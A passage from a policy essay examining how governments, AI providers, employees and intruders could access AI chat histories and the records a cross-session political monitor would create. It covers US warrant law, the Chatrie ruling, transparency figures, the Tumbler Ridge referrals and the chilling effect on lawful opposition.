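| Court order | A judge, if specific facts show that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, such as detailed logs of its use |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, answers and uploaded files |

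OpenAI (2026) requires at least a subpoena before it identifies a user, and a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over conversations. Microsoft has a similar rule. In the earlier example, a prosecutor loyal to the president could therefore learn the name and payment details behind a coalition member's account without a judge's approval. To read the coalition's legal strategy, the prosecutor would have to convince a judge that it was probably evidence of a crime. That is a serious obstacle where judges are independent, although the judge would hear only the prosecutor's side.

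OpenAI tells users about a government demand for their data before it discloses the data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar promise. A user who hears in time can ask a court to block the demand. But courts can order providers not to tell the user, who then finds out only when the order expires, which could be after an election.

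A provider may also disclose data without a legal demand if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI asks agencies that request data this way to explain why they can't wait for a subpoena or warrant. An official could describe a planned mass protest as such an emergency, and the provider might have only hours to decide whether to believe the claim.

Access also depends on location. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which asks Irish authorities to provide a judge-authorised order. Other governments normally have to go through diplomatic or similar channels, though the company sometimes answers them directly.

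### Whether the statute covers AI conversations

Pfefferkorn argues in a March 2026 lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots like ChatGPT, even though Congress passed it decades before they appeared. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the content of a communication. On that reasoning, both the prompt and the AI's answer are content, so the government needs a warrant to obtain them.

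Federal investigators seem to agree. An agent seeking a ChatGPT user's data in 2025 cited the act in the warrant application, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the developer of Grok. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied standard wording, and the xAI warrant remains sealed. xAI's policy is also vaguer than OpenAI's, since the company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

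*Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI also cited the act when it asked a US court to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. The judge refused, but the case was a civil lawsuit and involved no police demand to OpenAI.

The act applies less clearly to the records a monitor generates about users. It defines content as "information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A summary of an election lawyer's conversations seems to fit that definition, and so does a label such as "Plan legal challenges to the northern district count". A link between two accounts that share a payment card probably doesn't, so a prosecutor might get it with a court order or even a subpoena. A risk score is harder to classify, because it is only a number but is calculated from what the user wrote.

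By May 2026, federal courts had apparently not even decided whether the Constitution protects chatbot histories. A monitor's designers should therefore assume that a government could get the scores and links more easily than the conversations. The links alone could show who belongs to the coalition (section 2).

In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) reports from a discussion among technology companies and civil society groups that AI providers may hold information they have inferred about users as well as what users typed. Whether a government can get this information depends on whether the provider keeps it and can connect it to a particular person, and monitoring a user across sessions requires both.

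### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

The 2025 ChatGPT warrant came from an investigation of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. An undercover agent was chatting online with a site administrator whose name investigators didn't know. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and answers. In one prompt, the administrator had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

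Prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified a suspect by a prompt to ChatGPT and two of its answers. The warrant ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's name, login details, session history and IP addresses for April 2025. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet.

This was a kind of reverse search, because the investigators started with a prompt and worked back to a person. But Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* explains that it wasn't a dragnet, because the investigators wanted one user, already had strong evidence against that user, and described a prompt and two long answers that almost certainly belonged to a single account. By contrast, a demand for everyone who searched for the address of a suspected arson would also catch party guests, taxi drivers and delivery drivers.

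If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find every user who typed something similar. Its policy requires government requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they concern, which should rule out a demand for data on everyone who asked about emergency powers. Pfefferkorn asks whether the company would enforce that rule if a prompt matched many users or concerned a protest.

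A political monitor would make dragnets easier because the provider would already have done the search. Instead of guessing which words the coalition used, an investigator could ask for every account under a particular label, or for everyone the provider had flagged as a possible plotter. In the earlier example, the list would contain about 10,000 innocent accounts and 90 guilty ones.

### What *Chatrie* decided about location data

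The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. But under the *third-party doctrine*, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, it gave little protection to records held by companies, because customers who give information to a bank or telephone company accept the risk that it will reach the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for mobile phone location records covering a week or more.

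The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) widened that exception. The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, a warrant for data on every phone near a place at a certain time. Google had to search Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. It then gave them more data on the movements of nine of those phones, and finally the names of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a court later convicted. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

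On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that police conduct a search when they obtain Location History data, even if the data covers only two hours. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Location History was more precise than the records in *Carpenter* and that police could use it to look back at anyone's movements. She also compared it to a personal journal that users would regard as their own. The government argued that users had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves a similar choice, and that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things.

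The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid, which requires probable cause and a precise description of the search. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled at least the second and third steps invalid, because the police could choose whom to examine more closely without asking a judge. The police had first asked for further data on all 19 phones and cut the list only because Google insisted, whereas another company might have handed over everything.

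### Whether the ruling extends to prompts

There is a good case for extending *Chatrie* to AI conversations. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users consider their own even when a company stores them. A chat history fits that description at least as well. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, finds that the reasoning could protect a broad range of personal data stored online.

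Prompts can be more revealing than searches. Best Lawyers points out that a prompt is often a whole paragraph in which someone reasons aloud and discloses a motive. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search history. NACDL, an association of US criminal defence lawyers, argues that prompts deserve the same protection.

However, the justices ruled only on location data and did not overrule the third-party doctrine. A chatbot user deliberately types something for the company's system to process, whereas a phone with Location History on records its position while the owner does nothing. Pennsylvania's highest court has disagreed with Colorado's about search history. *Your Google search history can be used against you in court* (Scolforo, 2026) describes the Pennsylvania case, in which investigators used search history to identify a former prison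 guard as a suspect. Pfefferkorn also expects litigation whatever the Supreme Court says, because many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly.

The argument for protecting prompts seems stronger than the argument for protecting derived records, such as risk scores. People write prompts deliberately, as they do emails, and Kagan used email as an example of private material. No user would think of a risk score as a personal journal, and most would never know it existed. But the phone companies in *Carpenter* also created their location records for their own purposes, and the Court protected those records because they revealed so much about people's lives.

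Even if *Chatrie* covers a monitor's records, the government could still obtain them with a valid warrant. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes two possible tests for searches that cover a group. The stricter test would require probable cause to believe that everyone in the group had committed the crime. A list of flagged accounts on which only one in 112 was guilty would clearly fail it.

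The looser test, which Justice Kavanaugh suggested during the hearing, would require probable cause that each person could provide evidence, either as a suspect or as a witness. Under this test, a prosecutor might get the names of the coalition's members by arguing that anyone working on the disputed count could have seen something. Laperruque and Ringrose warn that the test could allow fishing for information about people at a protest.

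### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly counts of government requests. In the table, *non-content* requests are for account details, *content* requests are for conversations or files, and *emergency* requests are made without a subpoena or warrant. The latest figures are from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The table does not include OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2025.

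| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic had listed no report for the first half of 2026 by 23 July, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its transparency page.

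These numbers are small for companies with so many users, but OpenAI's have risen quickly. Requests for account details and for content each grew about elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Some of that increase reflects ChatGPT's growth. Shibu reports in *OpenAI Made More Money in the First Six Months of the Year* that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. Requests for account details also roughly quadrupled between late 2024 and late 2025.

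ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). Requests for account details nearly tripled in the following half-year. User growth probably doesn't explain the increase, because ChatGPT would have needed about 2.2 billion weekly users to grow as fast.

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed user content in response to 62 of 75 requests, covering 84 accounts in total. If each of those 62 requests covered at least one account, none could have covered more than 23. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have handed over thousands of people's conversations under a single ordinary legal demand in that period. It also disclosed account details for 307 accounts in response to 146 requests.

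The counts do not show why a government wanted the data. A request about a child abuser and one about an opposition organiser each add one to the total. The counts also do not show how many users learned of a request in time to contest it.

National security demands are even harder to judge. The US government lets companies report them only in broad ranges, so OpenAI could say that it received between 0 and 249 in late 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reports a range of 0 to 99 for all of 2024, and publishes such figures a year late. Either company could have received no demands at all, or enough to cover the leadership of a national campaign.

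Governments can get some data without going through the AI provider. Police have read ChatGPT conversations on a suspect's phone, in one vandalism case with the suspect's consent. Agencies also buy personal data from brokers, which lets them avoid asking a court. Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* weakens the legal case for such purchases, but the purchases are hard to challenge because they are secret.

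### Political use of these powers

The best-known American example of political surveillance is COINTELPRO, a set of covert programmes the FBI ran against domestic political groups between 1956 and 1971. The FBI first targeted the Communist Party, and later civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents used what they learned to break up marriages, get people fired and set groups against each other. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later found that the FBI had approved more than 2,000 such actions.

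The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr. began as an inquiry into a supposed threat to the government and turned into an attempt to destroy an opposition leader. The FBI's stated reason for watching him was that communist advisers might be influencing him, and the attorney general approved a wiretap on that basis in 1963. A year later, the FBI sent King recordings from bugged hotel rooms with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The public learned of COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert program against domestic political groups, only after activists stole files from an FBI office in 1971.

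More recently, the US government has demanded the names of people who criticise it. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security used administrative subpoenas, which a judge does not have to approve, to ask Meta who ran accounts that posted about immigration raids in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the subpoenas, and the department withdrew them in January 2026, before a court could rule on them. In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the department had sent hundreds of similar subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord, and that some of the companies had complied in some cases.

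The *Washington Post* reported that a retired man in Pennsylvania emailed a government lawyer in October 2025, asking for mercy for an Afghan asylum seeker. Within hours, Google told him that the lawyer's department had demanded data about his account. Federal agents later came to his house.

A warrant requirement does not rule out cases like these either. In January 2026, FBI agents with a warrant searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took a phone and laptops. They were investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents. Congress had passed the Privacy Protection Act to limit searches of journalists' material, but such protections help only if officials and judges apply them.

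The subpoenas went to email and social media companies, so they don't prove that governments will ask AI providers for the same thing. But they show that officials use the weakest legal demand against critics, and that its targets can sometimes defeat it if someone tells them in time. Governments might be able to use that same weak demand to obtain the links a political monitor makes between accounts. EFF, a digital rights group, wants AI companies to promise that they will fight bulk demands in court, warn users in advance and publish how many bulk demands they receive.

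### States that require storage and reporting

Some governments require providers to keep records they might otherwise delete. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist police and state security agencies. Russia passed laws in 2016 that require many online services to store the content of users' messages for up to six months and make it available to the security services.

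China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI also require a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity to take action against the user, keep relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Illegal activity includes "inciting subversion of state power". In 2009, a Chinese court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison on that charge, partly for a manifesto calling for constitutional democracy. Providers in China therefore already have to report anything they discover that the ruling party defines as a power grab.

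Governments can also obtain user information from foreign companies. Yahoo's Hong Kong business gave Chinese authorities information about the account of Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed the government's censorship instructions to a website abroad. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison in 2005. If an AI provider with a political monitor opened an office in a country like China, authorities could demand similar information from its local staff.

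### Pressure without a legal demand

A government can also pressure a provider without a subpoena or warrant. Anthropic won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, then fell out with the Department of Defense over how the department could use Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute reportedly centred in part on Anthropic's wish to prevent the use of its products for mass surveillance inside the United States. The company also objected to fully autonomous weapons.

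On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Anthropic sued, and Fortune (2026) described relations as an "uneasy truce" by July.

A second confrontation had begun on 12 June, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, including foreign members of its own staff, after finding potential weaknesses that someone could misuse. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect security risks and "report any malicious activity to the US government". Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions.

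OpenAI has also accepted a government request, restricting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June (Bernama, *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*, 2026).

These disputes show how much a government can do to a provider that refuses its demands, although none of them was about handing over a list of users. The government had an ordinary security reason to want reports of malicious activity. But if Anthropic had a political monitor, an official could argue that a flagged power grab was malicious activity and that the company had already agreed to report it.

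The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to voluntarily give the government conversations or account records. It makes exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the provider's rights or property, which a company under pressure might interpret broadly. But a company might also gain from refusing. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic resisted the Department of Defense. Public support helps only when the public knows about the pressure, and a private request for a few names would be much easier to hide than an order to every federal agency.

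### Monitoring that the law requires

So far, the government has been asking for records that a provider chose to create. If Congress required providers to monitor users for power grabs, the monitoring itself could count as a government search. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company acting on its own, but it can apply when the company acts for the government.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug tests for railway workers. The railways were private companies, and some of the tests were optional for them. The Court still applied the Fourth Amendment to all the tests, partly because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and a share of the results.

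Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it but explicitly does not require them to look for it. For that reason, courts have generally treated the companies' scanning as a private search, which needs no warrant. A law that required companies to monitor users for power grabs would remove this defence, and a real plotter could then ask a court to throw out the evidence because the company had searched without a warrant.

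The government might still win. In *Skinner*, the Court allowed the tests without warrants because they served railway safety rather than ordinary law enforcement, and a government could argue that preventing a coup is a similar special need. But a drug test covers one worker on one occasion, while cross-session monitoring would follow millions of people's political work for months. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a federal appeals court ruled against a program closer to such monitoring, in which police aircraft recorded much of the city for 12 hours a day.

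Congress could try to avoid the question by leaving the monitoring voluntary and requiring providers to report only what they find. A court might then ask how voluntary the monitoring was. If a provider had started looking for plotters in order to get export restrictions lifted, a defence lawyer could reasonably compare it to the railways.

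## What the provider can do with the records

A provider doesn't need a subpoena or warrant to read its own records. The Stored Communications Act generally lets a company look at what it stores. Anyone designing a political monitor therefore has to consider what the provider, as well as a government, might want from it.

### The provider's political interests

AI companies have a lot at stake in politics. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* mentions changes the company wants to SB 53, California's safety law for the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stricter regulation. Both companies also want government contracts.

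AI providers also have opponents in court. In November 2026, Ontario's Court of Appeal let Canadian news publishers proceed with a copyright suit against OpenAI, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Some of those publishers' reporters presumably use ChatGPT.

OpenAI has already sought private information about a critic, though by subpoena, not by reading chats. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with an OpenAI subpoena for his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that this was a normal step in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. If a provider's critics draft their letters in its chatbot, the provider already holds some of what such a subpoena asks for.

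Cross-session records would make that material easy to find. The table shows what a provider could learn and do. There is no public evidence that an AI provider has done any of these things.

| Whose use | What the records could show | What the provider could do with it | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' staff | Drafts of an AI bill, and which concessions a legislator would accept | Brief its lobbyists | Little in US law. A promise not to sell data doesn't cover the provider's own use |
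| Journalists | Unpublished findings about the provider, and hints about sources | Find the employee who leaked | Little, if the terms allow searches that protect the company |
| Campaigners | Plans, volunteers and internal disagreements | Prepare a reply before the campaign starts | A promise not to sell data would stop it from selling the list, but not from using it |
| Rival companies | Product plans and code that a rival's staff paste in | Copy the product or launch first | Business contracts, which usually rule out training on customers' data by default. Staff who use personal accounts have less protection |

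The first part of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (March 2026) compares the published terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five promise in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers the promises genuine. But the promises only restrict what other companies can do with the data. Privacy policies commonly let a company use personal data to improve its service, prevent misuse and protect its legal rights, and a company's lawyers could argue that finding a leaker protects its legal rights.

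European law treats political opinions as sensitive data, which a company may use only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so American users depend mostly on state laws and the company's promises.

### Training, advertising and personalisation

Providers already use conversations for commercial purposes. Christakis found that all five services train their models on consumer chats by default. On at least two of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. A coalition member who had switched training off could therefore hand over a legal strategy for training by clicking thumbs-up on one draft.

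Every provider also reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warns users of this in the chat interface. A provider may keep a chat that someone has reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes it.

Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* describes similar research by Jennifer King and colleagues (2025), who read 28 policy documents from six US developers. All six train on chats by default. Companies with several products, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, routinely combine chats with data from a user's searches, purchases or social media. King gives the example of a system that might classify someone who asks for heart-friendly recipes as having a health problem, and then show them ads for medicines. A system could similarly assign a political label to a volunteer who asks for help with a canvassing script.

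In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. Personalised advertising is on by default. If the user has also left ChatGPT's memory on, the system draws on past chats and stored memories to choose the ads.

OpenAI already combines information from many sessions to sell advertising, and a supporter of political monitoring could fairly ask why preventing a coup is a worse reason to do so. One answer is that an advertising system doesn't need to work out whether someone is organising against the government. But if a safety team labelled users this way, an advertising or lobbying team might find the labels useful. Christakis recommends that providers separate safety work from training and analytics in their settings and disclosures, which would at least make it easier to notice if the labels were passed to other teams.

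### Employees and intruders

Other technology companies have searched their own users' data to protect themselves. In 2012, Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail account to find out who had leaked its software. When the search became public in 2014, Microsoft said its terms of service allowed it. After an outcry, the company promised to refer such cases to the police instead of inspecting customers' private content.

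ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained data from journalists' TikTok accounts, including IP addresses. The employees wanted to know whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff suspected of leaking. The company fired four people.

Employees also look up users for personal reasons. In 2010, Google fired an engineer, David Barksdale, for breaking its privacy rules, after reports that he had accessed teenagers' accounts.

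The Twitter case most closely resembles what a political monitor would have to guard against. US prosecutors said that in 2015 Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, looked up more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia, including those of critics of the Saudi government. He left for Saudi Arabia before investigators could arrest him. In 2022, a jury convicted his former colleague Ahmad Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent.

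None of these cases involved AI conversations. But a foreign government that recruited someone with access to a political monitor could get a list of organisers, already sorted by subject and linked to one another, without having to know which dissidents to look for.

Outsiders can also steal data about users. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how developers used OpenAI's website, including some developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the theft did not expose chats, passwords or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

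The damage was limited because Mixpanel did not hold users' conversations. But political risk scores are small and easy to store in an account file. If a provider kept them with customers' contact details, a similar intrusion could reveal who had been flagged even if no conversations were exposed.

### How a conversation reaches the police

Providers also send information to the police without being asked. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles possible violence:

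1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers and blocklists.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context and look at relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. Investigators assess the more serious cases against a structured set of criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones.
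4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

According to the same document, a worrying pattern may appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's reviewers therefore already look beyond a single session when they suspect violence.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), and it didn't say how many of the reports were justified. At that pace, OpenAI would make about 400 referrals in six months, roughly half the number of government requests it received in the first half of the year. The company plans to publish regular figures from 2027, starting with a Community Safety Report (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

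Anthropic also refers users to law enforcement. Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's human reviewers had flagged the conversation, in which she later mentioned a new gun.

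In another case, a San Francisco user allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) found no published threshold for either report. An unsigned San Francisco Focal article, *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), counts at least nine police reports by Anthropic this year about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in Claude conversations, and the company gave police the users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

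Any company would report threats against its staff, but an AI provider can search millions of private conversations for such threats, and it is judging threats against itself. If it also monitored conversations for political power grabs, it might have to judge a campaign to break up the company or take it into public ownership.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. One lawsuit says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

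OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its rules then required for a report. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, although it has a system for catching banned users who return.

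The letter also says that OpenAI no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it makes a referral, and that it would report the same account today. The company had begun loosening its criteria several months earlier, so the shooting wasn't the only cause. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister had also threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly.

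A week later, the AI minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send it to the police (Osman 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, describes talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. If a provider monitored political activity, a minister could similarly ask it to reassess every campaigner it had flagged in the past year.

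Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The September complaints allege that OpenAI's safety investigators recommended telling the police, and that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a political strategist, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and said the investigators report to Kwon. No court has decided who is right. If the allegation is true, the people who manage the company's political relationships were deciding which users to report to the police.

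*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia's courts. On 7 December, the company also argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). A provider can therefore search a user's history for evidence in its own defence, which is reasonable when the case is about that history.

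Four days earlier, the judge who refused to seal the shooter's conversations had allowed only narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The act also generally forbids a provider from voluntarily giving users' conversations to the government, so if other courts decide that it doesn't cover chatbots, users would have to rely more on the company's own policy.

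### Whether the monitor's purpose would widen

OpenAI's monitoring for violence has broadened in a little over a year. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the earlier rules, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the latest changes.

| When | What OpenAI did or planned |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Might tell the police about an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", but did not refer cases of self-harm |
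| February 2026 | Had dropped the expectation that a user would discuss a target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | Described warning signs that appear only across conversations |
| October 2026 | Announced more cautious answers for users whose recent chats show warning signs, and limits on questions about past mass attacks whatever the user's reason for asking |
| October 2026 | Was working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent |

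These changes have lowered the standard for action and increased the number of people affected. All of them concern violence or self-harm, so they don't show that a monitor built to prevent shootings will later be used for politics. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI also promised to get better at finding banned users who return, which means getting better at linking accounts. The same ability could be used to connect the members of a coalition.

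Most of the pressure on providers also favors reporting users. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits for failing to report one user. People a provider wrongly reports may never find out why the police came and would have a much harder time suing.

OpenAI's threat reporting already includes something like a political category. In February 2026, the company described requests that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had made to ChatGPT. The user asked for help with an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations. From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a large effort to suppress dissent. The same threat report covers dating scams and fake law firms,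 according to Sophia's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

Exposing that operation probably helped the dissidents it targeted. But to expose it, OpenAI had to read a user's political work, judge it illegitimate and publish that judgment. With a monitoring category for power grabs, a provider would do the same in domestic politics, where it has more to gain or lose.

Violence monitoring alone probably wouldn't produce such a category. Almost everyone agrees that a school shooting is wrong, but in a disputed election each side might want the provider to report the other, and a company that sells to both has good reason to stay out. That could change quickly after a coup attempt prepared with a chatbot, because ministers would ask why nobody had reported the account, as they did in Canada.

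The current referral rule tests for imminent harm, so it would be of little use against a fragmented power grab, which may involve no violence and cause no harm for months. To catch one, the provider would need a looser rule for politics than it has for shootings, and would have to apply it when the evidence is weaker. If it built a monitor for coups, officials could then ask it to cover election interference, and later unlawful protests. Each request would require only a new label on existing records.

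### The providers' case

Providers can reasonably reply that their monitoring prevents real harm. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Florida man, Darren Zhou, who repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to hurt his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to local police, who found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. A provider that never read flagged conversations could not have alerted the FBI.

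The law also requires some reporting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Those reports are clearly not an abuse of power. But the law doesn't require providers to report a suspected power grab, so a provider that reported one would be using its own judgement.

OpenAI limits who can see users' conversations. Its reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, and users can appeal against a ban. Kwon says the investigators try to protect privacy while making decisions they may think about for the rest of their lives. Many of them probably take the work seriously, but Twitter and Google also had rules against looking up users, and some employees broke them.

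A provider that misused its records would also risk losing customers. Christakis argues that trust is becoming a competitive advantage, and a bank or law firm could move to another provider within weeks. This risk should discourage a company from using chats for lobbying on a large scale, because many employees would know about it and one might talk. It does less to deter a single executive who wants to know what one journalist is writing. Microsoft changed its policy only after a criminal case revealed the Hotmail search, and ByteDance at first denied the reporting about its surveillance.

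Critics outside the companies disagree about the remedy. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require reports of violent threats, because the only people now checking the safety systems are "the same people who make money" from them. Both concerns apply to a political monitor. A legal duty to report would bring the provider closer to the government, while leaving the decision to the provider would let a company with its own political interests choose whom to report.

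## Judging how far monitoring deters lawful opposition

Monitoring political use of an AI system could weaken the opposition even if the provider reports no one for years, because people who know about the monitoring may stop asking the system for help. This chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do.

### How a narrow rule deters a wide range of requests

Suppose a provider announces that it monitors only for power grabs. The coalition's volunteers know they aren't planning one, but they can't tell which of their requests the monitor will flag. The provider can't publish detailed criteria, because the aide would use them to stay just short of being flagged. The safest choice for the volunteers is therefore to avoid the whole subject, including requests that would never have been flagged.

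Cross-session monitoring makes it harder for users to guess what will look suspicious. A careful user can judge whether a single conversation looks bad, but a harmless question about recount deadlines could complete a pattern, the rest of which may come from other people's accounts.

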